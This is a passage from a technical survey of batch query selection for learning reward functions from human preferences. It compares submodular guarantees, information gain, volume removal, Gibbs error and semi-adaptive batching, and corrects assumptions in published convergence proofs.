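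Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk analyse compromises between the two, which add several queries at once by their current gains before recomputing the gains. Their analysis uses the supermodularity ratio η, the smallest possible ratio between what a group of items adds together and the sum of what its members add separately. For a monotone submodular objective, a step that adds q queries out of b closes at least a fraction qη/b of the remaining gap to the best batch. A pair always adds at least as much as its better member, so η is at least one half for pairs. Building a batch of ten as five pairs therefore guarantees at least 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the best joint gain, compared with guarantees of 65% for adding queries one at a time and 10% for top-score selection.

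These are worst cases, but the difference also appears in practice. In *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) compared the two rules for choosing labelled images, in batches of ten, to fine-tune a classifier on ten categories. Conditional greedy selection gave clearly higher accuracy and found more images from the relevant categories. They expect the gap to widen with larger batches. Because the experiment used image labels, it supports the general point about redundancy but doesn't show how large the effect is for preference queries.

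### A trap in the 2018 objective

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) write their batch objective as H(I_1, …, I_b | w), the joint entropy of the answers given w. Read literally, this is the term that G subtracts. If answers are independent given w, it is a sum with one term for each query, so it cannot penalise redundancy. In the table above, it is 0.94 for both pairs. A query with two identical options has the highest possible entropy given w, one bit, because the person can only guess. Maximising the formula as printed would therefore select batches of these uninformative queries.

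The intended quantity is probably the entropy under the current belief, H(I_1, …, I_b). The paper describes the independence assumption behind top-score selection as false, which makes sense for this entropy but not for the quantity as literally written. The joint entropy penalises repetition, giving 1.68 bits for the repeated query and 2.00 for the complementary pair, but it also gives 2.00 bits for two queries with identical options.

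Biyik and colleagues' 2024 paper uses mutual information, which subtracts the noise and gives those two useless queries a score of zero. Mutual information is the right objective, but the paper's batch methods approximate it using scores for individual queries and distances between queries, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee does not cover them.

### Gaussian answers and the link to determinants

The joint gain has a simple formula if each answer is a number instead of a choice. Suppose the person reports w·ψ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the belief about w is a standard normal distribution. Put the ψ vectors of the batch into a matrix Ψ, one per row. The answers then have covariance ΨΨᵀ + σ²I, of which σ²I is noise. Subtracting the two entropies gives

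G(A) = ½ log det(I + σ⁻²ΨΨᵀ)

In this formula I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance, unlike the σ that set the scale of similarity earlier.

Suppose two queries have ψ vectors of length 1, let σ² = 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The determinant is then 4 − c². A single query yields 0.5 bits, two identical queries yield 0.79, and two perpendicular queries yield 1. A query and its mirror image have c = −1, so the formula correctly gives them the same 0.79 bits as two identical queries.

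This formula connects joint gain to determinantal point processes (DPPs). Let L = I + σ⁻²ΨΨᵀ, with one row for every query in the pool. The submatrix L_A is the matrix in the formula for G(A), so a DPP with this L assigns batch A a probability proportional to exp(2G(A)), with G in natural-log units. Its most probable batch is the one with the largest joint gain, and the greedy search for that batch is conditional greedy selection.

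This also explains why the same greedy search can have both a strong guarantee and a very weak one. The logarithm of a DPP's determinant is always submodular, but the 1 − 1/e theorem also requires that it never decrease as queries are added. The identity matrix in L ensures this, because each new query multiplies the determinant by at least 1. In Biyik and colleagues' DPP, the diagonal entries are at most 1 when the score is information gain in bits, so adding a query lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged. The theorem therefore does not apply, leaving only the b^O(b) bound.

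Even with the identity matrix, the guarantee applies to the logarithm of the determinant, which is the scale on which information adds up. If the best batch has a determinant of 1,000, greedy search is guaranteed to find one with a determinant of at least 1,000^0.632, or about 79. The hardness results for determinants therefore still stand.

Greedy search often does much better than its bound. In one example, three queries have ψ vectors (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and σ² = 0.1. The first query has the highest individual score, so greedy search picks it and then either of the others, which gives 3.15 bits. The best pair is the last two, which gives 3.46 bits, so greedy search gets 91% of the optimum despite making the wrong first choice.

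After a round of answers, the belief has a different covariance Σ, and ΨΣΨᵀ replaces ΨΨᵀ in the formula. Two queries then count as similar if they test the same remaining uncertainty, and directions the learner already knows well contribute little. The features' units also stop mattering, because rescaling a feature and its weight cancels out in ΨΣΨᵀ as long as the prior changes to match.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that answers are numbers. With σ² = 1, it gives 3.3 bits for a ψ vector of length 10, but a choice between two options can never provide more than 1 bit. A common fix is to replace σ⁻² for each query with p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one answer at the current best estimate of w. This value is at most ¼ and approaches zero for questions with an obvious answer. The formula becomes more realistic but is still an approximation, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee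 applies to the approximate gain.

Hübotter and colleagues apply the Gaussian formula to neural networks by treating the network as a linear function of its internal features, with Gaussian weights. This makes it practical to compute the joint gain for large pools.

### The cost of 2^b answer patterns

No such formula exists for real preference answers. Calculating H(I_1, …, I_b) exactly requires the probability of each of the 2^b possible patterns of answers. With 1,000 samples of w, scoring one candidate for the tenth place in a batch takes about a million multiplications. Scoring a shortlist of 200 takes about 200 million, and scoring the full pool of 500,000 takes about 500 billion. At b = 30 there are about a billion patterns, and scoring even one candidate takes too much computation.

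Cuong, Lee and colleagues need the same sum to compute a related score in *Active Learning for Probabilistic Hypotheses Using the Maximum Gibbs Error Criterion*, and they conclude that it restricts their method to small batches. They add that small batches may be preferable anyway when a few annotators each need a long time per label, because a batch with one query per annotator keeps everyone busy and lets the learner use the labels as soon as they arrive.

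The usual remedy for larger batches is to estimate the joint entropy by sampling. The program draws a w from the belief, simulates the person's answers, and estimates the probability of the resulting pattern by averaging over all its samples of w. It repeats this for many simulated patterns and averages −log of the estimated probabilities to estimate the joint entropy. A few thousand simulated patterns can replace a billion exact ones. The guarantee becomes slightly weaker. If estimation errors lead the learner to choose queries whose gain is up to ε below the best available, the guaranteed value of the batch drops by at most bε.

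Sampling w creates a different limit. A belief made of 1,000 equally likely samples has an entropy of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so no batch can appear to provide more than that. Nineteen unrelated queries at 0.53 bits each would reach this limit. Beyond it, new queries seem nearly worthless whatever their real value, and their ranking depends mostly on chance. Large batches therefore need more samples of w as well as more simulated answers.

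Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk review two other shortcuts, both of which reduce the number of candidates to score. The first stores each candidate's gain from earlier steps. Under submodularity, a candidate's gain cannot rise as the batch grows, so its stored gain is an upper limit on its current one. If a newly scored candidate's gain exceeds every other candidate's stored gain, that candidate is the best and the program can skip the rest. This finds the same batch as a full search. The second shortcut scores only a random subset of the pool at each step. It achieves at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best value on average, and the total number of evaluations does not grow with the batch size.

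### From one round to a whole run

So far the comparison has been with the best batch in a single round. Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, compare a whole run with the best strategy that uses the same batch size. They prove that a simple greedy strategy is competitive with this optimum for problems that are adaptive submodular. (In some cases, they find, batches cost little even compared with asking one at a time.)

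The idea is to treat a batch as one large query whose answer is a pattern. Suppose answers have no noise. Let m be the total mass of the remaining candidates and m_y the mass of those that predict pattern y. The batch will remove an expected mass of

m − Σ_y m_y² / m

With two patterns, this expression reduces to 2ab/(a+b), the formula for a single query. Earlier answers can only shrink the m_y, and shrinking them never increases the expression. Batches therefore have diminishing returns, as single queries do, and the sequential theorem applies with batches in place of queries.

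The learner cannot find the best batch exactly, so it builds each one greedily and gets at least 1 − 1/e of the best available removal. Each round then closes at least (1 − 1/e)/k of the remaining gap to the best strategy with k batches, and after k rounds

value of greedy batches ≥ (1 − e^(−(1−1/e))) × value of the best batch strategy

The factor is about 47%. The learner would need about 1.58k rounds to bring it back up to 63%.

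Cuong and colleagues prove this constant for noisy answers, using an objective they call Gibbs error. Imagine drawing one w at random from the belief and using it to guess the person's answers to a batch. The Gibbs error is the probability that at least one guess is wrong:

Gibbs error = 1 − Σ_y p(y)²

where p(y) is the forecast probability of answer pattern y. For a single query it equals 2p̄(1 − p̄), the averaged form of volume removal. They prove a guarantee in each of three settings:

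| Setting | Best strategy used for comparison | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| All queries fixed in advance | Best fixed set of the same size | 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% |
| One query at a time | Best sequential strategy | 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% |
| k batches of b queries | Best strategy with k batches of b queries | 1 − e^(−(1−1/e)) ≈ 47% |

The theorems assume a finite pool, a correct prior and a fixed answer to each query that the learner discovers by asking. They do not assume that answers are independent given w. The proof replaces the candidates for w with lists of answers to every query in the pool, and moves all the noise into the prior over those lists. Each list fixes every answer, so the noise-free argument applies. A pool of 500,000 queries has 2^500,000 such lists, but the algorithm never has to write them down. When answers have no noise, the method is the same as Chen and Krause's, as *Robustness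 of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* points out.

The drawback of this generality is that the objective now rewards ruling out lists of answers, including the mistakes in them, which is not the same as learning w. In the worked example, the Gibbs error is 0.50 for one query, 0.65 for the repeated query and 0.75 for the complementary pair, so it does penalise redundancy. But it is also 0.75 for two queries with identical options, which reveal nothing about w. Volume removal has the same defect when choosing single queries.

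The 47% guarantee is also weak for the same reason as the 63% guarantee for mass removed. Gibbs error cannot exceed 1, and a single evenly balanced question already achieves 0.5. The good results that Cuong and colleagues report on text classification and on finding names in text are better evidence for the method than this guarantee.

Nguyen and colleagues note that maximum Gibbs error and maximum answer entropy always select the same next query when two-option queries are asked one at a time. They may disagree on batches, because a batch of b queries has 2^b possible answer patterns and the two measures can rank distributions over more than two outcomes differently. Their guarantees also differ. Nguyen and colleagues' counterexample for label entropy, a run with batches of size one, shows that no constant factor holds in general for entropy over whole runs. Conditional greedy selection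 with joint information gain is therefore near-optimal within each round, but no matching theorem covers the whole run.

The robustness paper shows that an incorrect prior lowers the expected value in the Gibbs-error guarantee by at most a constant times its distance from the true prior, including in the batch version. This result requires an objective that changes smoothly with the prior. Entropy does not meet this requirement in the paper's setting because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The paper proves that for such objectives, even a strategy that is optimal for a slightly wrong prior can perform badly under the true one.

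### When the objective is only approximately submodular

Diminishing returns can fail even when people's mistakes are independent, if the goal is to learn only part of w. The proof requires answers to be independent given the quantity being learned. Answers may be independent given all of w but still dependent given only one of its weights.

Suppose the learner wants to learn only w₁, the weight on speed. One query measures w₁ + w₂, where w₂ is the weight on comfort, and another measures w₂ alone. Use the Gaussian model with independent standard normal weights and a noise variance of 0.1. The first query provides 0.47 bits about w₁. The second provides none, because the weights are independent. Together they provide 1.32 bits, since the learner can use the second answer to estimate w₂ and subtract it from the first. The comfort query adds more information after the other query than before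 it, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

The submodularity ratio γ measures how bad such failures can be. It is the smallest value, over all groups of queries and all starting batches, of the sum of the queries' separate gains divided by their joint gain. A monotone submodular objective has γ = 1. Das and Kempe proved in 2011 that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is the usual 63% when γ = 1. In the speed example, γ is 0.47/1.32 ≈ 0.35 and the guarantee drops to 30%. With only those two queries in the pool, greedy selection of a pair would take both and lose nothing, but the bound also covers larger pools, where a learner might never pick the comfort query because it looks worthless at first.

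Hübotter and colleagues meet this problem because they want accurate predictions on a target set of inputs but may have to label inputs outside it. If every input they can label belongs to the target set, their objective is submodular and conditional greedy selection has the full 1 − 1/e guarantee. Otherwise their bound depends on γ. In preference learning, the same problem would arise for a company that wants to rank one set of responses but asks its annotators about different ones.

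Finding γ exactly would mean checking an exponential number of groups, so researchers bound it from the structure of the problem. Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk do this for linear Gaussian models. They also refine the guarantee using curvature, a measure of how much an item's value falls when everything else is already in the set. If the curvature c is small, the guarantee for a submodular objective rises to (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is 79% at c = 0.5. This is unlikely to help with a pool of 500,000 preference queries. Once the learner has the answers to 499,999 of them, the last one adds almost nothing, so c is close to 1 and the guarantee is about 63%.

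## A convergence theorem for batched preference queries, and its assumptions

The guarantees for conditional greedy selection compare it with the best batch, or with the best strategy that also works in batches. Bıyık and Sadigh chose a stronger rival: the best sequential strategy. Their Theorem 3.1 covers top-score selection and successive elimination. Suppose the best sequential strategy asks k queries. Either method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume once it has asked

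b × k × ln(1/ε) queries

where b is the batch size. Volume here is a share of the original belief, not of what remains.

### From one query to a batch

With b = 1, the formula is the guarantee for asking one query at a time. Sadigh and colleagues described this guarantee as a bound on the number of iterations needed to converge. Sadigh (2017) proves it in her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. She notes that the removed volume is adaptive submodular and adaptive monotone, so Golovin and Krause's theorem applies.

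This property also holds when answers are noisy. Let m₊ be the mass that would remain if the person picked ξ_A, and m₋ the mass if they picked ξ_B. Under the logistic formula, m₊ and m₋ add up to the current mass, and the query removes 2m₊m₋/(m₊ + m₋) on average. Every other answer multiplies the mass of each candidate w by a probability, which is at most 1. So m₊ and m₋ never grow as answers come in, and neither does the expected removal.

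Sadigh's learner maximises the volume removed in the worse case, whereas the theorem requires maximising the average volume removed. However, the two scores rank two-option queries in the same order.

Top-score selection and successive elimination always keep the highest-scoring query, so every batch contains the query that a sequential learner with the same belief would ask. Bıyık and Sadigh's proof for batches relies on this and assumes the worst case for the other b − 1 queries, which is that they remove nothing.

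The published proof is a few lines long and skips a step. In a batch of ten, the other nine answers also change the belief, so the batched learner soon departs from a sequential learner's path. The argument about the remaining gap still works, because it holds from any belief. Suppose the learner has removed F in expectation and the best strategy would remove F*. The top query closes at least 1/k of the gap F* − F, and the other answers cannot restore mass already removed. Each round therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap, whatever else is in the batch.

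The proof also describes the retained query as the one with the highest "conditional entropy", although the 2017 result is about volume. As with the paper's batch objective, this description works if the entropy is computed under the current belief, but not if it is computed given w. For example, a query that gives ξ_A a 60% chance under every w has an entropy of 0.97 bits given w. A query that gives ξ_A a 90% chance under half of the belief and a 10% chance under the other half has an entropy of only 0.47 bits given w, but it removes more volume.

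### Sixty rounds either way

Take batches of ten, ε = 0.05 and a best strategy that asks 20 queries. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the guarantee of 95% requires the following:

| Strategy | Answers | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best sequential strategy | 20 | 20 |
| Greedy selection, one query at a time | 60 | 60 |
| Top-score selection or successive elimination, b = 10 | 600 | 60 |

Batching adds 540 answers, or 1,740 with batches of 30, and leaves the number of rounds unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that batching saves rounds, although that is the main reason to use it. Real runs probably do save rounds, but the proof cannot show this because it treats nine answers in ten as worthless.

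For the same reason, the theorem's bound doesn't depend on how diverse the batch is. The bound is 600 answers whether the other nine queries are copies of the top query or good questions on other subjects. So the theorem is no reason to prefer successive elimination to top-score selection.

The proof also doesn't need batches of equal size. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the first queries are the most informative. The bound would still be 60 rounds, with fewer answers in total.

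A comparison with the best batched strategy can show that batching takes fewer rounds, if someone knows how good that strategy is. Suppose, for illustration, that the best batched strategy needs four batches of ten to remove as much volume as 20 sequential queries. Under Cuong and colleagues' bound, greedily built batches would remove 95% of that volume in about 1.58 × 4 × 3 = 19 rounds, or 190 answers. The number of batches the best strategy needs is hard to determine, and neither theorem gives this figure.

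The 95% target is also easy to meet, for the same reason as the 63% guarantee. Five evenly balanced queries remove 97% of the belief on average, so a learner that keeps finding such queries would pass the target long before round 60.

### Which other methods keep the top query

The proof requires only that every batch contain the highest-scoring query, which the two clustering rules do not ensure.

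Greedy DPP selection qualifies because its first pick is the top-scoring query, as long as scores have any weight. If the score is volume removal, the theorem should hold for this method too, although this is an inference from the proof that Biyik and colleagues do not claim. By the same reasoning, the theorem should cover conditional greedy selection, and even a batch of the top query and nine random ones.

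Replacing greedy search with an exact search for the most probable DPP batch can lose the guarantee, because the exact search may leave out the top query. In the earlier row of three queries, greedy search keeps the top query, which is in the middle, but an exact search would return the two outer ones. Sampling a batch at random from the DPP can also miss the top query.

### The errors that the theorem ignores

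Bıyık and Sadigh list three assumptions, each of which sets some source of error aside.

**Candidate queries.** The learner chooses from a pool of random trajectory pairs, and the theorem assumes that the best pair in the pool is as good as the best pair the robot could produce. The proof works without this assumption if the rival strategy is limited to the same pool, but the theorem then doesn't cover better queries outside the pool.

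In a driving simulation with an ideal simulated user, Sadigh found that searching the continuous space of trajectories led to a significantly more accurate reward than searching a fixed sample. The advantage disappeared when the program could choose any vector ψ without having to find two trajectories that produce it. She explains that ψ has far fewer dimensions than a trajectory, so a sample covers the space of ψ well. She also warns that the feasible queries may all be poor. The guarantee would still hold in that case, because it compares the method with a rival limited to the same queries.

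**The noise formula.** The theorem assumes that the program updates its belief with the logistic formula P(I | w), but the program uses the substitute min(1, exp(I w·ψ)). A little algebra relates the two:

min(1, exp(I w·ψ)) = P(I | w) × (1 + exp(−|w·ψ|))

The extra factor is close to 1 if w gives one option a much higher reward, and 2 if w gives both the same reward. Each update therefore overweights candidates that give the two options similar rewards, by a factor of up to 2. Over a batch of ten answers, this distortion could in principle reach a factor of 1,024.

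The substitute also breaks a step in the proof. Sadigh's worst-case score ranks queries in the same order as the average score only because the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The substitute's two values add up to 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|), which varies from query to query.

The program represents its belief about w with 1,000 samples. If they were independent, the error in a forecast p̄ would have a standard deviation of at most 0.016. An error of that size hardly affects volume removal, because the score is flat near its peak. A query with a true forecast of 0.45 removes 49.5% of the remaining mass on average, compared with 50% for a perfectly balanced one.

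But the samples come from a Markov chain, where each sample depends on the one before, and they may cover the belief badly. Sadigh points out that the belief is log-concave, so it has no separate peaks where a sampler could get stuck, and that algorithms with proven running times exist for such distributions. In practice, her program uses an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, starting from the peak of the belief.

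A learner that searches for queries in a continuous space faces a non-convex problem, so it may stop at a query that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that this is why their sequential learner did poorly on two of their simulated tasks. A batched learner avoids this error because it scores every pair in its pool.

### When the chosen query is not the best one

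Golovin and Krause's guarantee for approximate greedy selection makes it possible to put a price on some of these errors. If every batch contains a query that removes at least 1/α as much volume as the best one available, the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of α. In the example with 20 queries and ε = 0.05, the bounds become:

| α | Rounds | Answers, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 600 |
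| 1.5 | 90 | 900 |
| 2 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 |

The method can still converge if a round occasionally fails. If every third round removed nothing, the other rounds would still close their share of the gap, and 90 rounds would be enough.

With volume removal, the learner can often bound α without knowing the best query, because no two-option query removes more than half of the remaining mass on average. If the search returns a query with a forecast of 0.4, which removes 48% on average, then α is at most 0.50/0.48, or about 1.04.

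This also extends the guarantee to medoid selection in many cases. If every query on the shortlist has a forecast between 0.4 and 0.6, any batch from the shortlist satisfies the condition with α = 1.04, and the bound rises only from 60 rounds to 63. A shortlist of the top 200 out of 500,000 may well be that balanced. But a batch drawn at random from the same shortlist would have the same guarantee, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer clustering.

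Sometimes there is no useful bound. The search may return a lopsided query with a forecast of 0.02, which removes about 4% of the mass. Without a full search, we can't tell whether a better query exists, and the ceiling of one half implies only that α is at most 13. The problem is worse if the samples misrepresent the belief, because a query that looks balanced on the samples may then remove almost nothing from the true belief, and the program's estimate of α will also be wrong.

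### Volume removal gives identical options the highest score

When a query shows the same option twice, ψ = 0 and the logistic formula gives each answer a 50% chance for every w. The query therefore gets the maximum volume removal score, one half, even though its answer leaves the belief unchanged, because every candidate w loses half of its mass and rescaling restores it.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of K copies of one trajectory maximizes average volume removal, for any K. Average volume removal is 1 minus the sum of the squared forecast probabilities of the K answers. That sum is smallest when every probability is 1/K, which is the case when all the options are identical.

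The convergence theorem puts no limit on the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, so "convergence" is a misleading name for it. A learner that asks 20 times for a preference between two identical options removes all but about a millionth of the mass, and no strategy can remove more on average. This learner meets the guarantee perfectly but learns nothing about w.

In the first round, all 500,000 queries have the same score under the logistic formula. The prior is uniform over the unit ball, so for every w that favours ξ_A, −w favours ξ_B equally strongly. The two answers to each query therefore have equal predicted probability.

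When the two options are identical (ψ = 0), the substitute formula instead equals 1 for both answers, so no mass disappears and the score is zero. Ignoring the approximation therefore moves this query from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The table compares the scores for three other queries. A "clear" query is one where |w·ψ| is so large that the person almost never makes a mistake.

| Query | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, substitute | Information gain (bits) |
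|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Close call: w·ψ is 1 for half of the belief and −1 for the rest | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Clear, with the belief split 75 to 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Clear, with the belief split evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The substitute ranks the best of the four queries first, whereas the logistic version has a three-way tie. But both versions rank the close call above the 75–25 query, which provides five times as much information. These two queries also illustrate the broken step in the proof. Averaged over the person's answers, the substitute removes 0.375 of the mass with the 75–25 query and 0.32 with the close call, so the 75–25 query has the higher average score even though the close call has the higher worst-case score.

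Sadigh's thesis uses the same symbol for the function that updates the belief and the function inside the score, which suggests that her program also scored queries with the substitute. That may be one reason volume removal worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the search is non-convex and so tends to stop at some other local optimum, which may be a more informative query.

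Nearly identical options are a more realistic danger. In the paper's example, a household robot can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range of speeds the person might prefer, but the person can't tell the two options apart.

Bıyık and colleagues also tried letting people answer "about equal". Identical options are then no longer the exact optimum, but they still score very well. With the smallest noticeable difference set to δ = 1, as in the paper, the predicted probabilities for an identical pair are 27% for each option and 46% for "about equal". The average volume removal is 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, compared with 0.50 for a clear question that splits the belief evenly.

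Their main remedy was to replace volume removal with information gain. They tested both scores by asking one query at a time. Across four simulated tasks, simulated users without the "about equal" option averaged 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Learning the reward was also faster with information gain.

Fifteen people then took part in two simulated tasks, and 12 took part in a task with a Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned through information gain. These results support the change of score, but they don't establish whether the guarantee still holds under the new score.

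### The guarantee under information gain

Information gain is not adaptive submodular in general. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates for w and no noise, and nine of them predict that the person will choose ξ_A. The query's expected information gain is 0.47 bits. The answer to another query then eliminates eight of those nine. The two remaining candidates predict different choices, so the first query's expected gain rises to 1 bit. Adaptive submodularity rules out such a rise after an observation. The probability mass the query is expected to remove, by contrast, falls from 0.18 to 0.10 of the original belief.

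The proof of Theorem 3.1 fails if information gain replaces volume removal. The proof requires every query in the best strategy to be worth at least as much now as later, but with information gain, a query may become valuable only after a particular answer. Nguyen and colleagues' example with distractor questions shows how severe the loss can be.

A weaker guarantee does survive, although neither paper derives it. Let the rival be the best fixed list of k queries, chosen before any answers arrive, and suppose its answers would provide G* bits about w. The argument has four steps:

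1. Suppose the learner has gained G bits so far, on average. Asking the whole list now would bring the total to at least G*, so the list is still worth at least G* − G on average.
2. If answers are independent given w, the list is worth no more than the sum of its queries' separate gains. At least one of its queries is therefore worth 1/k of the list's value now.
3. The query with the highest information gain is worth at least as much as that one, and the batch contains it.
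4. The other answers in the batch cannot reduce the expected information, so each round closes at least 1/k of the gap on average.

After k ln(1/ε) rounds, the learner has at least (1 − ε)G* bits on average. If the fixed list used for comparison has 20 queries, 60 rounds are again enough to guarantee 95% of G* on average. More diverse queries still don't improve the bound, but the bound is on information about w, so a learner cannot meet it by asking about identical options.

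Bıyık and colleagues' bound for information gain is therefore correct if "the optimal sequence of queries" in their theorem means a fixed list. If the sequence may depend on the answers, the distractor example contradicts it.

The 2024 paper by Biyik and colleagues extends the 2018 work and uses information gain in its simulations, but it contains no convergence theorem. Bıyık and Sadigh had listed convergence guarantees among their contributions. The 2024 paper leaves them off its list and does not explain why the theorem is gone. Its only theorem, in an appendix, is the e^b bound on the determinant for maximum coordinate rounding. The weaker guarantee against a fixed list would apply to its top-score, successive elimination and greedy DPP methods, with the same caveats about sampling. However, its user study still used successive elimination with volume removal, so the 2018 theorem is the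 relevant result for those queries.

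## How much fixed batches can lose against asking one at a time

Under Bıyık and Sadigh's theorem, a learner that asks in batches of b queries may need up to b times as many answers as one that asks one at a time, because the proof counts only one useful query per batch. The actual loss can be calculated exactly for the simple problem of locating a single threshold.

Suppose the threshold is at one of 1,024 equally likely positions and every answer is correct. Each query tests one point to find which side of it the threshold is on. A sequential learner halves the range with each query and needs 10 queries. A learner that asks b queries at once does best to space them evenly, which divides the range into b + 1 equal parts.

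| Rounds | Queries per round | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

With N positions and r equal rounds, the total number of queries is r(N^(1/r) − 1) whenever N^(1/r) is a whole number. For N = 1,024, going from ten rounds to five adds only 5 queries, but going from two rounds to one adds 961. If each round takes a day regardless of its size, going from ten rounds to five saves five days.

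With batches of ten, the learner needs three rounds and 30 queries, three times as many queries as when asking one at a time. Each batch yields at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, while ten sequential queries yield 10 bits. In general, the most a batch of b queries can yield is a fraction log₂(b + 1)/b of what b sequential queries would, which is 67% for batches of three and 16% for batches of 31.

This loss is hard to see when queries are scored by how much belief mass they remove. A batch of ten queries removes 91% and ten sequential queries remove 99.9%, so the batch scores more than 90% as high.

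### Closing a batch when the pending answers matter

Batching can also do as well as asking one query at a time. Suppose w has ten weights whose signs are unknown and independent, and each query tests one sign. No answer affects which query is best next, so all ten can go into one batch. The best batch size depends on the problem, and *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) lets the algorithm choose it.

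Their semi-adaptive greedy algorithm fills a batch by conditional greedy selection, and they call a query's gain, averaged over the pending answers, its semi-adaptive value. What is new is the rule for closing the batch. Before adding a query, the algorithm computes a ratio called the information gap:

information gap = max_e E[Δ(e | o)] / E[max_e Δ(e | o)]

Here o is everything the learner will have observed once the pending answers arrive, and both averages are over those answers. The numerator is the value of the best query the learner can choose now. The denominator is the average value of the best query it could choose after waiting. Waiting never makes the choice worse, so the ratio is at most 1. The name is a little confusing, because a ratio near 1 means waiting would gain almost nothing. The algorithm keeps adding queries while the ratio is at least 1 − ε. When the ratio drops below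 that, the learner sends out the batch, updates on the answers and starts another batch.

In the threshold problem, suppose the objective is the mass removed and a query at the midpoint is pending. A second query at one quarter has a 50% chance of falling in the half that survives, where it would remove a quarter of the original mass on average, so its semi-adaptive value is 1/8. If the learner waited for the first answer, it could query the middle of the surviving half and remove a quarter for certain. The ratio of the two values is 0.5, so for any ε below one half the batch closes after one query and the algorithm asks one query at a time. With the ten independent signs, the ratio stays at 1 and all ten queries go into one batch.

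The guarantee is close to the sequential one. If the objective is adaptive submodular and adaptive monotone, the algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the value of the best sequential strategy with the same number of queries, k. On average, each query it adds is worth at least 1 − ε times as much as the best query available given all earlier answers, so it closes at least (1 − ε)/k of the remaining gap to the best strategy's value. The bound then follows from the standard argument for greedy algorithms.

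The number of rounds takes a separate argument:

1. Call a query strong if its expected gain is close to the best gain available now, specifically at least 1 − ε/2 of it.
2. When a batch closes, the information gap is below 1 − ε, so every strong query has at least an ε/2 chance of losing that status once the answers arrive.
3. With n queries in the pool, on the order of log n rounds therefore leave no strong query with high probability, and the best available gain has dropped by a factor of 1 − ε/2.
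4. After on the order of log k such drops, the gains are so small that the remaining queries hardly matter.

The total is O(log n · log k) rounds. Stopping there loses a little more value, so the final guarantee is 1 − 1/e − 3ε.

The constants hidden in that notation are large. For a pool of 500,000, 100 queries and ε = 0.1, the formula in the proof gives a bound of about 53,000 rounds, while a sequential learner would finish in 100. The bound drops below the number of queries only when k exceeds roughly 110,000. The theorem shows how the number of rounds grows for very large problems. A project with a few hundred queries can use its closing rule but not its round count.

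The closing rule also requires a lot of computation. To estimate the denominator, the program must simulate many sets of pending answers and search the whole pool for the best query for each set. With 1,000 samples of w, 1,000 simulated sets and 500,000 pairs, that takes around 500 billion multiplications each time it checks whether to add a query.

Volume removal has a further problem when answers are noisy. If every answer is right 60% of the time, the learner gives each possible answer a probability between 40% and 60%, so every query removes between 48% and 50% of the remaining mass, whatever the earlier answers were. The information gap never falls below 0.96, and with ε = 0.1 the algorithm would put all its queries into one batch. It would still meet its guarantee, because no strategy removes much more mass than any other. Information gain would distinguish good queries from bad ones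 here, but it is not adaptive submodular, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### Hidden bags

Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that no strategy can guarantee a constant fraction of the best sequential value if its number of rounds grows more slowly than log n.

The proof uses n items assigned at random to k bags, with the assignment hidden from the learner. The bags hold 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(k−1) items, so n = 2^k − 1. The sizes printed in the paper do not add up to its printed total, but the construction works with these sizes. The learner picks k items, and its score is the number of different bags they come from. Picking an item reveals every other item in the same bag.

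A sequential learner never picks from the same bag twice, so it scores k. In a batch, the unrevealed items all look alike, so any choice is as good as a random one. But about half of the items are in the largest bag, a quarter in the next and an eighth in the one after, so a random batch mostly comes from the largest few bags. On average, a batch of b items comes from about log₂ b + ⅓ different bags, which is 3.7 for ten items.

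With 20 bags, there are about a million items. A learner that picks one item at a time reaches all 20 bags in 20 picks. With two batches of ten, it reaches at most 7.5 bags on average, and with a single batch of 20, it reaches 4.7. To reach half of the bags, the learner needs about one round for every six picks. Since the number of picks, k, is about log₂ n for n items, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to log n.

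The same construction gives the penalty for a fixed batch size. Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that batches of size b can guarantee at most a share of order (log b)²/b of the best sequential value. Counting the bags directly, as above, gives a slightly smaller share, of order (log b)/b, which has the same form as in the threshold problem.

The argument behind Bıyık and Sadigh's factor of b requires only a monotone, adaptive submodular objective and a batch that contains the top query, so it applies to the bags too. With the bags, even the best batched learner needs on the order of b/log b times as many picks as a sequential one. The proof's pessimistic estimate of what the other nine queries in a batch of ten contribute is therefore close to accurate for adaptive submodular objectives in general. Any much better bound would have to use a property specific to preference queries.

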